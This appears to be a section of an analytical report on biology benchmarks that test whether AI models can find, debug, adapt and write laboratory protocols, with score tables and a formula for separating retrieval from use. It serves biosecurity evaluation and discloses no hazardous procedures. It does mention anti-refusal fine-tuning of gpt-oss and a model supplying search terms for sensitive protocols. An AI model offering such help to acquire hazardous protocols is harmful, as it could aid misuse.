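Astra did worse on public protocols, scoring 41.4% on open-ended ProtocolQA, about the same as the median specialist and well below OpenAI's 54% threshold. Counting refusals as correct raises its score only to 45.4%. OpenAI now describes the 54% as the 80th-percentile score of its 19 specialists, but called it a consensus score in its reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

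Astra scores about 13 points below the threshold on the published protocols and 12 points above it on the private ones. Contamination would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, because a model that relied on looking up or remembering protocols should compare better with experts on published protocols than on private ones. Looking up the originals therefore can't explain Astra's strong result on TroubleshootingBench.

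These results do not rule out contamination as a factor, because the two tests used different experts, kinds of error and possibly grading standards. TroubleshootingBench's threshold may also be low because the specialists had to answer questions outside their fields. If so, a broadly trained model would have an advantage unrelated to where the protocols came from.

Astra's ProtocolQA score also makes xAI's figures harder to interpret, because Grok 4.5's 87.0% is more than twice as high. Astra is one of the most capable models available, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain most of that gap. The tests may have differed in their questions, their grading or the websites the models could reach. To interpret a ProtocolQA score, readers need to know which sites the developer blocked.

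### Training a model to find inserted errors

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, by training it further after its release. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, so they concentrated on that skill and studied whether practice at finding inserted errors closes the gap.

gpt-oss was trained to identify errors that o3 had put into protocols from the internet. The training material also included BioLP-bench and other biology questions, and the model learned to use a web browser while it reasoned. The evaluation organisation METR and other outside groups gave feedback on the work.

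The trained gpt-oss model still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols. It improved on many biology tests, but the researchers attributed most of the gains to the browser and to training that stopped the model from refusing. Both the original and the trained gpt-oss did significantly better on TroubleshootingBench than three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though those models did not get the same extra training.

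The result has at least two possible explanations. Practice on artificial errors may not prepare a model well for the errors that scientists wrote into TroubleshootingBench, which would support Ho and Berg's doubts about realism. But gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA, whose errors are artificial too, so this mismatch can't fully explain the result. The model may also have lacked knowledge that practice questions couldn't supply. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and cut back some other biology material, although a comparison with a similar model suggested that the cutback had little effect.

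The researchers did not test a version trained without the inserted errors, so the study doesn't show how much training on them helped. The study also tested only one open model from 2025, and Astra has since passed the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test doesn't use full protocols, so it avoids the problem of a public original. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and has 322 questions about practical work with viruses. Virologists, including some doctoral candidates, wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. They chose methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology.

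Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image. Between four and ten statements follow, and the model has to select every true statement and no false ones. A harmless example, invented here, shows how this works. A student transforms *E. coli* with a plasmid for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, leaves the plates in the incubator too long and finds tiny colonies clustered around the large ones. The statements might be:

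- The tiny colonies probably lack the plasmid.
- Removing the plates sooner would have reduced the number of tiny colonies.
- The heat shock was too short.
- A tiny colony is as good a source of the plasmid as a large one.

Only the first two are true. Bacteria with the plasmid break down the ampicillin around them, which lets bacteria without the plasmid grow nearby. The question doesn't contain an altered procedure, so there is no original to compare it with. The model has to know how the procedure works and fill in the steps that the description leaves out.

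Guessing hardly helps with this format, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. The strict marking also means that scores understate how many statements people judge correctly. If a specialist judges each of six statements correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is *p*⁶. The 36 virology experts SecureBio tested scored 22.1% on average, which under these assumptions corresponds to judging about 78% of the individual statements correctly. In an earlier version, which asked for a single answer, the average human score was 40%.

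The experts answered questions in their own areas of virology, and Ho and Berg note that they had access to the internet. So their low average isn't simply the result of unfamiliar subjects, as it may be on TroubleshootingBench.

In SecureBio's mid-2025 tests, o3 scored 42.0% and GPT-5's reasoning version scored 41.4%. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, making it the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score higher than all the human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship.

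Astra has the highest score so far. SecureBio measured 57.8% on a pre-release version, leaving out refused questions, and 57.7% on a second version of the test. OpenAI measured 55.8%, counting refusals as wrong. Under the same six-statement assumption as before, that score corresponds to judging about 91% of the statements correctly. The table compares Astra's results on the three tests. The scores with refusals left out are calculated from OpenAI's other two figures.

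| | ProtocolQA, open-ended | TroubleshootingBench | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Published protocols | Scientists' unpublished protocols | Situations written for the test |
| Number of questions | 108 | 156 | 322 |
| Form of answer | Free text | Free text | Every true statement in a list |
| Human specialists tested | 19 | 12 | 36 |
| 80th-percentile specialist | 54% | 36.4% | About 31% |
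| Astra, refusals counted as wrong | 41.4% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Astra, refusals left out | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| Astra, refusals counted as correct | 45.4% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

SecureBio's similar test of routine laboratory methods, including bacterial transformation, gives some evidence about proxy tasks. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 48.0% on it, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60%. The same models' virology scores were four to seven points lower and rose in the same order, so the harmless questions would have given a reasonable idea of progress on the virology ones. However, both tests have the same designers and type of marking, so part of the improvement on both could come from models getting better at this kind of question.

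Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about biological risk than ProtocolQA, because it targets practical knowledge of working with animal viruses. They are still wary of inferring uplift from a test that lists possible answers. The questions also give the model an expert's account of what happened. A novice may not know which details matter and could leave out the one that explains the failure.

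### What keeping the source secret controls for

A model can't look up or remember an unpublished protocol, so a good score on one is much better evidence of troubleshooting ability. The subject can still be familiar, since a private sheet for heat-shock transformation describes a technique that thousands of public pages explain. A model should be able to use that general knowledge.

The results for models with browsers suggest that the virology questions are hard to answer by searching the web. ChatGPT agent, with browsing switched on, did no better on them than earlier models. SecureBio also gave it 15 questions that o3 usually got wrong, and it failed those too. Poor searching doesn't explain these results, because the agent did better than o3 on ten questions from another SecureBio test, whose answers depended on finding particular publications. It answered four correctly, compared with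 an average of 1.5 for o3, though ten questions are too few for a precise comparison.

Because the protocols aren't online, these tests don't measure whether a model could help someone obtain a protocol. A model that searches well has no better chance of finding it than a model that can't search at all. TroubleshootingBench also gives the model an experienced scientist's own working instructions, which an outsider might have no way to get.

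In open-ended testing, experts have observed models helping to find documents. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to reach. SecureBio's experts found that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 avoided writing out explicit protocols for sensitive work but supplied search terms for finding existing ones and advice on adapting them. Neither observation includes a score or a comparison group, so they don't show how much time or effort the help would save.

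## The same questions with the source supplied or left to be found

A tester can measure how much a supplied document raises a model's score by asking the same question with and without the document. Tests built on unpublished protocols can't make this comparison. *LABBench2*, the set of more than 1,900 biology tasks described earlier, makes it for scientific figures, tables and DNA sequences but not for protocols, so it provides only indirect evidence about how well models find protocols themselves.

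### How the source reaches the model

*LABBench2* has three versions of its figure and table questions. One supplies only the image, another supplies the whole article as a PDF, and the retrieval version supplies neither. Each version has 101 figure questions and 100 table questions, all answered in free text.

Many of the DNA questions likewise come in different versions, with the sequence given in the prompt, supplied in a file or left for the model to fetch. When Laurent and colleagues announced the benchmark in February 2026, they explained that supplying the material in some versions lets testers see how much of a poor score comes from failed retrieval.

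The retrieval version differs somewhat from the search an experimenter would face. According to Laurent and colleagues, the specialists had to write questions that only one source could answer, and reviewers checked that each retrieval question contained enough information to identify that source. Someone looking for a protocol has no such assurance that the right article exists or that their question points to it. But they can often use any of several documents, as with heat-shock transformation, whereas *LABBench2* requires a particular one.

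### Figures and tables

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has the best score on all three versions of the figure questions on the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues maintain. It scored 66.3% when given the image, 64.4% when given the whole paper and 42.6% when it had to find the paper. Out of 101 questions, it answered two fewer correctly with the paper than with the image, and another 22 fewer when it had to find the paper itself.

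These scores probably all come from runs with web search and code execution switched on. The image score certainly seems to, because GPT-5.2 scored only 56.4% on the same questions without tools. Tool access matters most for retrieval, because a model without a search tool can't fetch an article. Its retrieval score is bound to be low and doesn't measure how well it searches.

A different model leads each version of the table questions. The best scores are 95.0% with the image (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5), 88.0% with the paper (Claude Opus 4.6, tied with Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and 70.0% with retrieval (GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.2). Subtracting one of these scores from another would mix the effect of how the models got the source with differences between the models. *TableQA2 (pdf)*, a leaderboard from Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark, lists every model's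 score with the paper supplied, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Model, table questions | Paper supplied, no tools | Paper supplied, with tools | Model must find the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% at most |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 85.0% | 70.0% at most |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 84.0% | 70.0% at most |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 82.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

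GPT-5.2 Pro lost ten points when it had to find the paper, though with 100 questions, chance could explain part of the drop. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro must each have lost at least 18 points, because no model scored above 70.0% on retrieval. With tools on, GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest score of the five models when the paper was supplied and the highest when it wasn't. The scores with the paper supplied were close, so their exact order is unreliable. Still, they gave testers no reason to expect GPT-5.2 Pro to come first at retrieval.

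Tools made little difference once the model had the paper. Gemini 3 Pro scored the same with and without them, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly lower with them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored seven points higher with them.

The cause of the errors in the retrieval version is less clear. These models are good at finding documents when the answer is mostly in the text. With tools, GPT-5.2 scored 81.5% on questions that required finding and reading a particular research paper, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 90% on similar questions about patents and clinical trials. So failing to identify the article probably doesn't account for all 22 of the figure questions that GPT-5.2 lost. Laurent and colleagues conclude that extracting information from a source remains a serious bottleneck even for models that can find the source. For example, a search tool might return an article's text without its figures, or only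 the abstract of an article behind a paywall.

If that is the main problem, the figure scores exaggerate how much worse a model would do if it had to find a protocol, since most protocols are text. However, authors often put detailed methods in supplementary files, and the best score on questions about supplementary material was only 36.8%, again from GPT-5.2 Pro. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is largely because the file types vary, from PDFs to spreadsheets. Only some of these questions concern methods, and there is no version with the file supplied, so the score doesn't separate trouble finding a file from trouble reading it.

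All these results come from models released in late 2025 or early 2026, and scores have since risen a lot. GPT-5.2 with tools averaged 60.9% across 14 of the benchmark's 15 subtests. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives overall *LABBench2* scores of 82.1% for that model, 81.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, with no breakdown by subtest or delivery. The retrieval gap may have narrowed, but the higher overall scores could also come from better reading of supplied material or a different choice of versions.

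### DNA sequences

Models usually scored only slightly better with a sequence in the prompt than with it in a file. On the cloning tasks, where the model designs a complete procedure, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a file when they had tools. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sequences, often 3,000 letters or more. A model that can run code can load a file directly, without copying thousands of letters accurately from the prompt. The file scores for GPT-5.2 Pro are misleading because OpenAI's interface for it did not accept the necessary file types.

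When the models had to retrieve the sequence, they did very badly, even with tools. The published figures for GPT-5.2 are for runs without tools, 9.5% in the original paper and 11.5% in a June 2026 rerun of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark with code from Generality Labs. These figures show roughly how often the model can answer with no source at all, so comparing them with a score with the sequence supplied would greatly exaggerate how much having to retrieve it lowers the score.

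How well a model finds sequences is also a poor guide to how well it finds protocols. To find a sequence, it has to retrieve an exact record from a specialised database, where several entries may have similar names, and a single wrong letter can make the answer wrong. Protocols are written in prose, turn up in ordinary web searches and often exist in several versions that would work.

### ProtocolQA2 always supplies the protocol

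ProtocolQA2 is the *LABBench2* successor to ProtocolQA, the multiple-choice test of planted errors. Its 125 questions have no answer options, and its protocols are longer and more complex. The protocols come from protocols.io, STAR Methods (the structured methods sections in Cell Press journals) and the question writers, who contributed some unpublished ones. In some questions, the model has to find the error in a PDF that looks like the published document.

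Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard gives the following scores. The table leaves out several repeat runs that appear to cover only some of the questions.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 41.6% |

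Every model did better with tools, but the runs with tools also used more reasoning, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to web search. Where search did help, it may have done so by finding the original protocol, which is the kind of contamination that led OpenAI to block websites.

GPT-5.2 scored 44.7% in the June 2026 rerun, compared with 41.6% in the paper. The rerun used a different setup, with the model working as an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. With 125 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost nine points, so the two results agree.

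The tester supplied the protocol as a file in all 16 leaderboard runs and in the rerun. The paper doesn't describe a version of ProtocolQA2 in which the model has to retrieve the protocol. The benchmark therefore lacks the most direct experiment, a comparison of a model's answers to the same questions when it is given the protocol and when it has to find it.

The planted error exists only in the test's copy, so a retrieval version would have to put the mistake in the description of what someone did. For instance, the question could describe a student who heat-shocked the New England Biolabs strain that needs 10 seconds for the more usual 30 and got few colonies, then ask what the student should change. One version would print the supplier's instructions, a second would attach them as a PDF, and a third would only name the strain. A model relying on general knowledge would probably see nothing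 wrong with 30 seconds. Looking up the original would then be the skill under test rather than a way to cheat.

### Why scores fell from LAB-Bench to LABBench2

Models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on *LABBench2* than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to several causes, including free-text answers and tasks that depend on files or retrieval. The drop therefore does not isolate the effect of making models find their own sources, though that is one of the most visible changes.

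Retrieval can't fully explain the lower scores, because scores also fell on the protocol questions, for which both benchmarks supply the protocol. Nor was retrieval new to the literature and database questions, which already required models to find information in LAB-Bench.

Removing the answer options probably accounts for a good part of the fall, because models can no longer guess or recognise the right answer. The questions also changed, with longer protocols and new database questions that cover more obscure information, chosen so that models can't answer from what they learned in training. Comparing versions of the same *LABBench2* question avoids most of these complications, so the 22 figure questions that GPT-5.2 lost are better evidence about retrieval than the overall fall.

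### How refusals distort the scores

Refusals can badly affect the score on a small test, as the cloning result shows. GPT-5.2 answered four of 14 questions correctly (28.6%) with the sequences in the prompt and tools available. In the rerun, it declined about 40% of the questions on biosecurity grounds. If it refused six, it solved half of the other eight. The 28.6% fairly describes what an ordinary user would get from the model, but it understates the model's ability.

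Refusals could also distort a comparison between supplied and unsupplied protocols. A model might refuse more often when the prompt contains a complete procedure that looks sensitive than when it contains only a short question. The score with the protocol supplied would then fall, and finding the protocol would look less important than it is. A tester could check for this by reporting the refusal rate for each version.

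The model that grades the answers can also refuse. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade two of GPT-5.2's 125 protocol answers and nine of its 168 answers to literature questions, and the testers left those out of the totals. Including them would barely change the protocol score, which would be between 44.0% and 45.6% depending on how the two answers were marked. The literature score, reported as 79.9%, could be between 75.6% and 81.0%.

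Refusals sometimes remove a model from the results altogether. IQuestLab's *UBio ARCK*, a leaderboard for life-science tests, omits the Claude models because they refused a substantial share of the questions. Their absence reflects Anthropic's safeguards, so it isn't evidence of how well the models know biology.

### Separating finding from using

A simple formula relates the score with a source supplied to the score without it:

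S(unsupplied) = p × S(supplied) + (1 − p) × S(memory)

Here *p* is the chance that the model finds the right source, S(supplied) is its score when given the source, and S(memory) is its score with no source and no way to search. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about protocols when given the protocols and 20% from memory, and finds the right protocol 70% of the time. Its expected score when it has to search is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Supplying the protocol would raise that score by 12 points.

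Rearranging the formula shows what that difference depends on:

S(supplied) − S(unsupplied) = (1 − p) × (S(supplied) − S(memory))

The difference is small if the model nearly always finds the source or can answer almost as well without it. If the model in the example could answer 50% of the questions from memory, supplying the protocol would add only three points. Supplying a protocol for heat-shock transformation probably makes little difference, since training data includes many descriptions of the method and a model could easily find another.

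The formula gives a rough estimate of *p* for GPT-5.2 on the figure questions, where it scored 64.4% with the paper and 42.6% without it. If it could answer none of them from memory, *p* is about 66%. If it could answer 10%, which is close to its score on the DNA questions without a source, *p* is about 60%. For the figure questions, finding the source includes getting a copy in which the figure is readable.

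The formula is exact for a single question, but it can be wrong for averages when the protocols that are easiest to find are also the easiest to debug. This is likely, because a popular protocol has many copies online and many discussions of what goes wrong with it. The invented figures below describe a test with equal numbers of popular and obscure protocols.

| | Popular | Obscure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
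| Chance of finding the protocol | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Score with the protocol supplied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Score from memory | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Score when the model must search | 73% | 19% | 46% |

With the averages, the formula gives a score of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%, but the model would score 46% because the protocols it finds are mostly the ones it is good at debugging. A tester who worked backwards from 46% would conclude that the model finds 72% of the protocols, when it finds only 60%.

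The error is the covariance between the chance of finding a protocol and the benefit of having it, S(supplied) − S(memory). Models may also answer better from memory when a protocol is popular, which would reduce that benefit and partly cancel the error. A tester can tell whether this happens only by looking at the questions separately.

The loss also varies with how well known the protocol is. When the model has to search for the protocol, its score drops by seven points on popular ones but by more than half on obscure ones. For someone who needs an obscure procedure, the score on a supplied protocol would be a much worse guide than the average suggests.

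Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the search as a simple success or failure. A model may find a document that is nearly right, such as a general transformation sheet that gives 30 seconds for the strain that needs 10, and might then give a worse answer than it would have from memory. It might also combine several incomplete documents into a good answer without finding the "right" one.

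Testers could avoid some of this guesswork by measuring *p* directly. Ai2, an AI research institute, has a version of LAB-Bench's literature test that scores models on ranking the papers likely to contain an answer, without asking for the answer. A similar test for protocols would show which ones a model can find. If testers also had the model's scores on the same questions with the protocol supplied and from memory, they could do the calculation for each question.

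In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) deliberately limited what models could recall by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training the models from scratch. In closed-book tests, where models had to answer from memory, the filtered models did much worse on the subject than models trained on unfiltered text. In open-book tests, where the prompt contained the relevant information, the filtered models could still use it.

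A model like that could help someone who already has the right document, but would give little help to someone without it unless the model could search. A supplied-protocol test might therefore give the filtered and unfiltered models similar scores and miss most of what the filtering achieved. The size of that effect is uncertain, because the models in the study were small and answering a question from a passage is easier than debugging a protocol. Debugging also takes background knowledge that the protocol leaves out, and filtering may remove some of that knowledge too.

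## Completing, adapting and writing protocols

Finding a protocol matters less if a model can write a good one itself. Several tests partly measure this ability by giving the model an incomplete protocol, or one for a slightly different experiment, and grading what it adds. Some supply all but one step of a procedure, while others supply only a short request and have the model write the whole protocol.

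### Filling a gap in a nearly complete protocol

Meta's BioProtocol Proxy, the multiple-choice test that helped to separate difficulty from skill on BioLP-bench, gives the model almost all of the protocol. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, outside experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote detailed protocols for obtaining, producing and scaling up each one. They then added variants for other methods and conditions, bringing the total to 60 protocols. In a missing-step question about heat shock, for example, the protocol might go straight from adding the plasmid to the 42°C water bath, and the model would have to pick the missing 30 minutes on ice from a list.

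Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b tied at just over 50%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.0% and Code World Model 43.6%, each with a margin of error of almost five points. gpt-oss-120b might have taken a small lead if it had not refused 3–4% of the questions. Meta gives no human score for this test.

Meta also tested the four models on 200 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge behind similar laboratory work. The same outside group helped to write these questions, which also had one right answer each. The models scored between 69.5% and 76.5%, and each did 20 to 26 percentage points worse on the protocol questions. Knowing about a procedure seems to be easier for these models than reconstructing its sequence, although the experts may have written harder protocol questions.

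### Changing a protocol that works

Scientists often have a working protocol for an experiment slightly different from the one they want to do. *BenchBench-Protocol* tests whether models can help them adapt it. Its makers work at Benchling, whose software scientists use to plan and record experiments. They compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had modified in that software and turned the differences into 149 tasks. The model receives a scientist's question, the published protocol and web search, and writes advice with its reasons. At least two reviewers with doctorates and bench experience checked each task.

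Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marks the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Each point has a weight *w* and receives a mark *m* of 0, 1 or 2. The score is:

Σ(w × m) / (2 × Σw)

In an invented heat-shock task, for example, a scientist asks how to adapt a published protocol for a plasmid that carries resistance to kanamycin. The protocol was written for a plasmid that carries resistance to ampicillin, and it skips the hour of recovery, as quick versions for that antibiotic often do. The plates now need kanamycin (weight 3). The scientist has to restore the recovery hour (weight 2), because kanamycin stops bacteria from making proteins, so they need time to make the one that protects them before they are exposed to it. The scientist should also record the change (weight 1).

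Suppose one answer gets the plates right, describes the recovery vaguely and omits the records. It scores (6 + 2 + 0)/12, or 67%, and the experiment might well work. A second answer covers the recovery and the records perfectly but leaves ampicillin in the plates. It scores (0 + 4 + 2)/12, or 50%, and the experiment fails because the ampicillin kills every cell. The rubric ranks the two answers correctly, but the percentages don't measure how likely each experiment is to work.

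The table gives each model's average over ten attempts per task, along with the average score of its best attempt.

| Model | Average attempt | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
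| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

The second column is an upper limit, because a user would have to recognise the best of ten answers to reach it, and a novice usually couldn't. Some of the low scores also have little to do with biology, because unusable answers count as zero. GLM 5.2 got the format wrong in 12.1% of attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused in 7.1%. Without those attempts, their averages would be about 42% and 37%.

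Despite the benchmark's name, only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying new or changed steps. Another 29 are mainly about troubleshooting, 38 about checking a plan, 35 about interpreting a result and 23 about deciding what to record. The models did relatively well at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, but worse at troubleshooting and adaptation. The benchmark's makers tentatively attribute the weaker results to a lack of tacit knowledge about what an expert would try first. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* gives examples of typical failures, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible signs that it isn't, or missing a small change in physical technique that can ruin the experiment. Singhal is president of Benchling, which offers to help customers improve AI for this kind of work.

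Web search didn't make the tasks easy. Grok 4.5 processed the most text, probably because it searched so much, but ranked seventh. This makes sense if the missing information is mostly bench judgement, which web searches are unlikely to turn up. The benchmark has no human baseline, and its makers chose difficult tasks, so the scores may understate how well models handle everyday adjustments.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports two more protocol tests, both with web search. In one, the model has to find and fix errors. In the other, created by Benchling, it has to extend an online protocol in new directions.

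| Model | Fixing errors | Extending a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.6% | 62.3% |

Opus 5 leads by ten points at extending protocols but comes third at fixing them. It scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.8 at extending protocols and less than two points higher at fixing them, so a developer that tested only fixing would have seen almost no progress between the two models. Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions, so some of this pattern could be chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point lead unless the test is small.

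### Assembling a protocol from parts

In *BioPlanner*, an early test, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) gave the model all the parts of a protocol and asked it to put them together. They began with 100 public protocols from protocols.io. GPT-4 rewrote each one as a short computer-style program, built from about ten functions specific to that protocol. For the heat-shock procedure, the functions might include one for incubating a tube and one for spreading cells on a plate. A laboratory scientist checked the programs and corrected 41 of them.

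The model under test then received the protocol's title, a short description and the list of functions, and had to write the program. This makes grading much easier, because software can check whether the model called the right functions in the right order. But the list can also reveal much of the procedure, for example when it contains only the functions for incubating, heating and plating.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both called about 90% of the required functions, which isn't surprising because the list contained only those functions. They were worse at putting the calls in order. The researchers measured this by counting the calls they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's program into the reference, then dividing by the length of the reference. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, or five corrections for a ten-call reference, and GPT-4 scored 0.40.

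Those figures come from runs in which the functions were listed roughly in the order of the original protocol. When the researchers shuffled the list, GPT-3.5's corrections nearly doubled to 0.95 and GPT-4's rose to 0.72, although GPT-4's results varied a lot between runs. The effect was more reliable in a simpler task, in which the models chose only the next function. There, shuffling cut GPT-4's accuracy from 70.6% to 57.0% and GPT-3.5's from 65% to 36.1%. The models' apparent planning ability therefore depended partly on clues from the order of the list.

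The result most relevant to the acquisition step came from a test that mixed in functions from other protocols. GPT-4 found only 49% of the right functions, and about half of its choices were wrong. When the extra functions came from similar protocols, it found 39%, and about two thirds of its choices were wrong. This test is closer to the situation of someone with several partly relevant documents, who has to decide which parts to use before putting them in order.

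The drop is partly an artefact of the scoring. Two protocols might have differently named functions for mixing, and a model that chose the "wrong" one lost credit even though the step would have worked. The models are also three years old, and current ones would probably do much better.

### Writing a protocol from limited information

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds several kinds of test from one collection of about 27,000 protocols, so performance at finding errors, ordering steps and writing a protocol can be compared on similar material. The scores come from ten models from early 2025 or earlier, on about 1,000 questions per task.

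In the error task, the model has to judge whether protocol text contains an error. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%. Random guessing would score about 50%, since the published figures imply that about half the texts contain an error. GPT-4-turbo flagged especially few texts. Its warnings were correct 80% of the time, but it caught only 16% of the errors.

In the ordering task, the model receives all the steps, shuffled. The best model restored the exact order 51.8% of the time. It usually came close when it failed, with a score of 0.81 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. That score means about 90% of pairs of steps were in the right order. One misplaced pair can ruin an experiment, as when someone plates the bacteria before adding the plasmid.

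In the writing task, models write a whole protocol based on key information from the original. Software counts an original step as present if one of the model's steps is similar enough in meaning. The share of original steps present is called step recall, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 42.8%. Only 20–32% of the models' steps matched any in the original. Asking Claude to reason about the task first lowered its recall to 39.2%.

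It is unclear how much of each protocol the prompts supplied. Liu and colleagues describe the task as assembling content and say the prompt already contains every necessary step. If so, a model could get nearly full marks by copying, so scores below 43% are hard to explain. Either many prompts omit necessary steps, or the models reworded and combined steps so much that the software failed to recognise them.

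The researchers also built ProAgent, a system that searches their protocol collection before it answers. Step recall rose from 42.8% to 62.2%, which suggests that the models lacked information. But the test questions come from the same collection. If ProAgent could retrieve the original of the protocol it had to write, some of the gain came from finding the reference answer. That would still show that having the right document helps, but it would be little evidence of how well ProAgent writes a protocol when no close match exists.

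ProAgent helped much less on 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, where accuracy rose from 60% to 64%, a gain of about four questions. One reason may be that LAB-Bench already gives the model the protocol, so the search adds little, as the formula in the previous section would predict.

### Writing from sources that the system finds

BioMARS 2.0 comes closest to performing the acquisition step. It is a set of AI agents connected to a robotic laboratory. Given a request such as growing retinal tissue from mouse stem cells, it searches the scientific literature and protocols.io, chooses one main source and extracts the operations, recipes and timings. It uses these to make a plan and write the protocol, and finally checks for missing steps and altered numbers.

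*BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with FlashRAG, a general toolkit that lets models retrieve documents. Each system wrote protocols for 47 tasks with each of four underlying models, for 376 protocols in all. The rubric gives up to 30 points for covering the request, 30 for accuracy, 20 for experimental logic, 10 for structure and 10 for detail. Its checklist came from the request and a source article. Software helped prepare the scores, and experts reviewed them.

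| Underlying model | FlashRAG | BioMARS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 86.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 78.4 | 94.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0 | 93.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.5 | 90.1 | 13.6 |

All four models scored higher with BioMARS than with FlashRAG, by margins too large for the choice of tasks to explain. How the system handled its sources mattered more here than which model it used, since GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the four, scored higher with BioMARS than any of the newer models did with FlashRAG.

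Most of the gain was in accuracy and detail. In one example, BioMARS included the oxygen level and the schedule for replacing the nutrient medium, which the FlashRAG protocol left out. Omissions like these also make published methods sections hard to follow.

The rubric defines accuracy as agreement with the source article. A system could therefore lose points for faithfully reporting an equally effective method from a different paper. This scoring suits BioMARS, which is designed to choose a single source and follow it closely. The comparison also changes search, planning and checking at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from finding better documents.

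A second test measured how well BioMARS turns written steps into commands for its robots. If a step says to change the medium every other day, the system has to work out that it should remove the old medium, put in the right new one and return the dish to the incubator. On 119 steps, it scored 94 out of 100 with Qwen and 93 with DeepSeek for choosing the right operations, but 83 and 72 for filling in known details such as the reagent. In one such error with DeepSeek, it chose the wrong medium.

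### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

We cannot tell how much worse a model performs as it receives less of the protocol by comparing these tests, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Test | What the model receives | What it produces | Grading | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioProtocol Proxy | A protocol with a gap or its steps out of order | A choice from a list | One fixed answer | 51.0% |
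| BenchBench-Protocol | A working protocol, a question and web search | Written advice | Weighted rubric, marked by a model | 59.2% |
| Benchling's test in Anthropic's card | An online protocol and web search | An extension of the protocol | Not described | 78.4% |
| BioPlanner | A description and the list of functions | A program | Match with the reference | 91% of functions |
| BioProBench, writing task | Key information from the original | A protocol | Similarity to the original steps | 42.8% of steps |
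| BioMARS 2.0 | A request and access to the literature | A protocol | 100-point rubric based on a source | 94.7 points |

The system that writes a protocol from a short request has the highest score in the table, but this doesn't show that the task is far easier than spotting a missing step, because the scores use incompatible scales. The different models also explain part of the gap, since the Meta models are from 2025 and the BioMARS ones include newer models.

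A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses and gives no credit for a partly correct answer. A rubric gives partial credit, so a protocol with one fatal mistake can still score above 90. These differences make scores hard to compare across tests, even when the tasks are similar. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% on one of Benchling's two tests and 78.4% on the other, though both involve building on an existing protocol.

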